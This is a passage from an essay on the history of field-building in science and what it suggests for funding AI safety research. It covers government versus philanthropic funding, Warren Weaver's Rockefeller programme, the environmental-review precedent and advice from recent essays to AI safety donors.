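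A similar conflict delayed public money for rice research but didn't stop it. Six years after refusing to fund IRRI, USAID was helping to pay for all four international centres. Congress can also overrule the executive, as it did in 2000 when it created the biomedical engineering institute although the head of NIH had opposed it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats held at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 midterms. It cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some were presumably concerned about electricity bills. Still, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down.

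The president could veto a strong law. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks that would be hard, and suggests starting with measures that both parties like, or attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. Congress often funds research that way, and funding restricts nobody. President Truman's veto delayed the National Science Foundation for three years, and the NIH grew rapidly in the meantime.

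The environmental movement may be the best precedent for a cause that business dislikes. Muehlhauser describes a 1969 law that required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. The leading environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with passing it and didn't at first think it important. Then they found they could sue agencies for missing or poor assessments, and the courts read the requirement broadly enough to demand fairly extensive research. Muehlhauser thinks this success owed a good deal to luck. A law requiring reviews of AI models could create a similar demand for safety research, whether or not anyone intended it.

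**AI safety may have much less time.** Weaver's biology programme ran for 18 years, and CGIAR was founded nearly 30 years after the first Mexican agreement. Wiblin thinks the next two years may be the most important AI will ever have.

The earlier fields took decades to build, but governments sometimes took over the funding quickly. Public donors organised themselves within two years of the aid agency heads' meeting at Bellagio, and NIH's grants to outside researchers grew about 25-fold between 1947 and 1957. AI safety research has already had 11 years of serious philanthropic funding, so much of the slow work of building the field may be done. However, NIH's growth followed a world war, which weakens this argument.

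If very powerful AI arrives within two or three years, it hardly matters who will be paying for the research in 2040, and donors should spend what they have on the most useful work. If progress takes longer, a handoff to government matters, and the field has time for one. Donors don't know which situation they are in, and hurrying can make a later handoff harder. High salaries and very large grants help a laboratory start quickly, but they also give it costs that a research council is unlikely to take on.

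**Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow faster than public funding.** In biology, NIH's budget soon grew much larger than the Rockefeller Foundation's. But philanthropy already leads in AI safety, and new fortunes from AI shares could widen that lead.

*A genealogy of AI safety* claims the opposite, that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023", but its method can't support this. It adds up only the grants it could itemise and leaves out donors' totals to avoid double counting. That gives $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The catalogue also stops in June 2026, just before Coefficient's largest grants. Government grants are probably easier to find in public documents, which would inflate their share.

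Rich donors can also discourage governments from funding a field. USAID's officials said that IRRI already had wealthy backers, and a finance minister could say the same of alignment. Donors could respond with a matching offer like the one John Hannah made at Bellagio. Open Philanthropy took a small step in that direction by funding part of NSF's programme.

Governments could still catch up. One per cent of US federal spending on university research is about $650 million a year, probably more than Coefficient's grantees spent in 2026. The new philanthropy also depends on shares that could collapse in value, while the American government has never cut its research budget by 80% in a year.

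### What writers have advised AI funders to do

Muehlhauser found in a 2017 study that the obvious ways of building a field often work, which is reassuring for Coefficient Giving because it has used nearly all of them. But most of the fields he studied had grown, so he would have found successful fellowships and workshops even if such programs usually failed.

He warns more specifically, based on cryonics and nanotechnology, against seeking publicity too early and disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. AI safety has had some of this trouble. Saphra compared outside researchers' distrust to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion" (Transformer). The harm seems limited so far, since many students are applying and the Alignment Project has drawn in economists and physicists.

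Weaver is a partial exception to this warning, because his programme flourished even though he gave almost nothing to the older leaders of American biochemistry. But he paid chemists and physicists whom other scientists already respected, and he did not tell the newspapers that biochemists had wasted their time. A funder can probably pass over a field's leaders if its grantees produce work that those leaders have to take seriously.

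A FreakTakes essay, entered for a prize on how to spend AI fortunes well, recommends that the OpenAI Foundation find several people like Weaver and let each one concentrate on a single very young field for many years. According to the essay, Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades and used the rest to look for his next field. Few foundations would allow this today, because most would become impatient or fire the person in charge. The essay is about research in general, and its suggestions include scientific instruments and hands-on experimental work, but the OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks, among its first three programmes, along with life sciences.

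The history supports part of the essay's argument. Weaver could learn a few sciences well because he concentrated on them, and he needed Raymond Fosdick to defend him. But he hedged more than the essay suggests, spreading his money across 39 projects within the field. Committed supporters also aren't enough, since cryonics had them for decades. Few people celebrate concentrated bets that failed, and nobody knows how many there have been.

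Muehlhauser quotes a different lesson from the political scientist Steven Teles, who studied the conservative legal movement. Teles thinks successful patrons made many bets and learned from the results. In 1980 a report for one of them criticised almost all the legal work they were funding, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to new organisations. A funder could follow both pieces of advice by committing to a field for a long time and changing its grantees often. Weaver did something like that when he judged which projects had changed biology and which had only added to it.

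Weaver's later role in helping start the Green Revolution is weak evidence that his earlier success wasn't just luck, though his admirers and *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* use it that way. The Mexican programme began without him, and Ford revived the plan for a rice institute. Weaver deserves some credit for the later work, but it isn't an independent second success.

If Weaver were choosing today, he might avoid AI safety as a whole because others are already paying for it, which is why he avoided most nutrition research. A new foundation that copied him would look for subjects that Coefficient, the companies and the British government have all neglected.

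FreakTakes adds that Weaver left a field when it no longer needed him and let other funders continue. The Rockefeller Foundation's guide for funders similarly concludes that setting a clear goal at the start makes it easier to decide when to stop. But Weaver's decision in 1951 depended on money that Congress had already voted. An AI safety donor who set a closing date now would have no such assurance. The Whitaker Foundation is a safer model because it gave years of notice and made universities share the costs.

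The last recommendation comes from *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay that takes Vannevar Bush as its model. Bush got President Roosevelt's backing for wartime research and personally recruited a few senior figures, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who then brought in the physicists. The essay argues that AI safety funders mostly wait for applications, and that they should instead approach the leaders of established research groups and offer enough money to change what the whole group works on. Its example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, two cryptographers whose ideas about catching cheats have become useful for checking whether AI developers keep their agreements. The essay found no public sign that a safety funder had ever approached them, although funders don't usually announce such conversations.

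Several of the earlier cases support active recruitment. Weaver looked for applicants himself, and the Rockefeller Foundation persuaded reluctant laboratories to work on rice in the 1980s. Bush's case is less useful because he had wartime conditions, the president's support and the authority to write government contracts. The main risk, which Weaver admitted in 1936, is that grants may only buy more of the same research. A cryptography group that accepts a large grant for AI safety may continue much the same work under a new title, and the funder would have to read its papers to find out.
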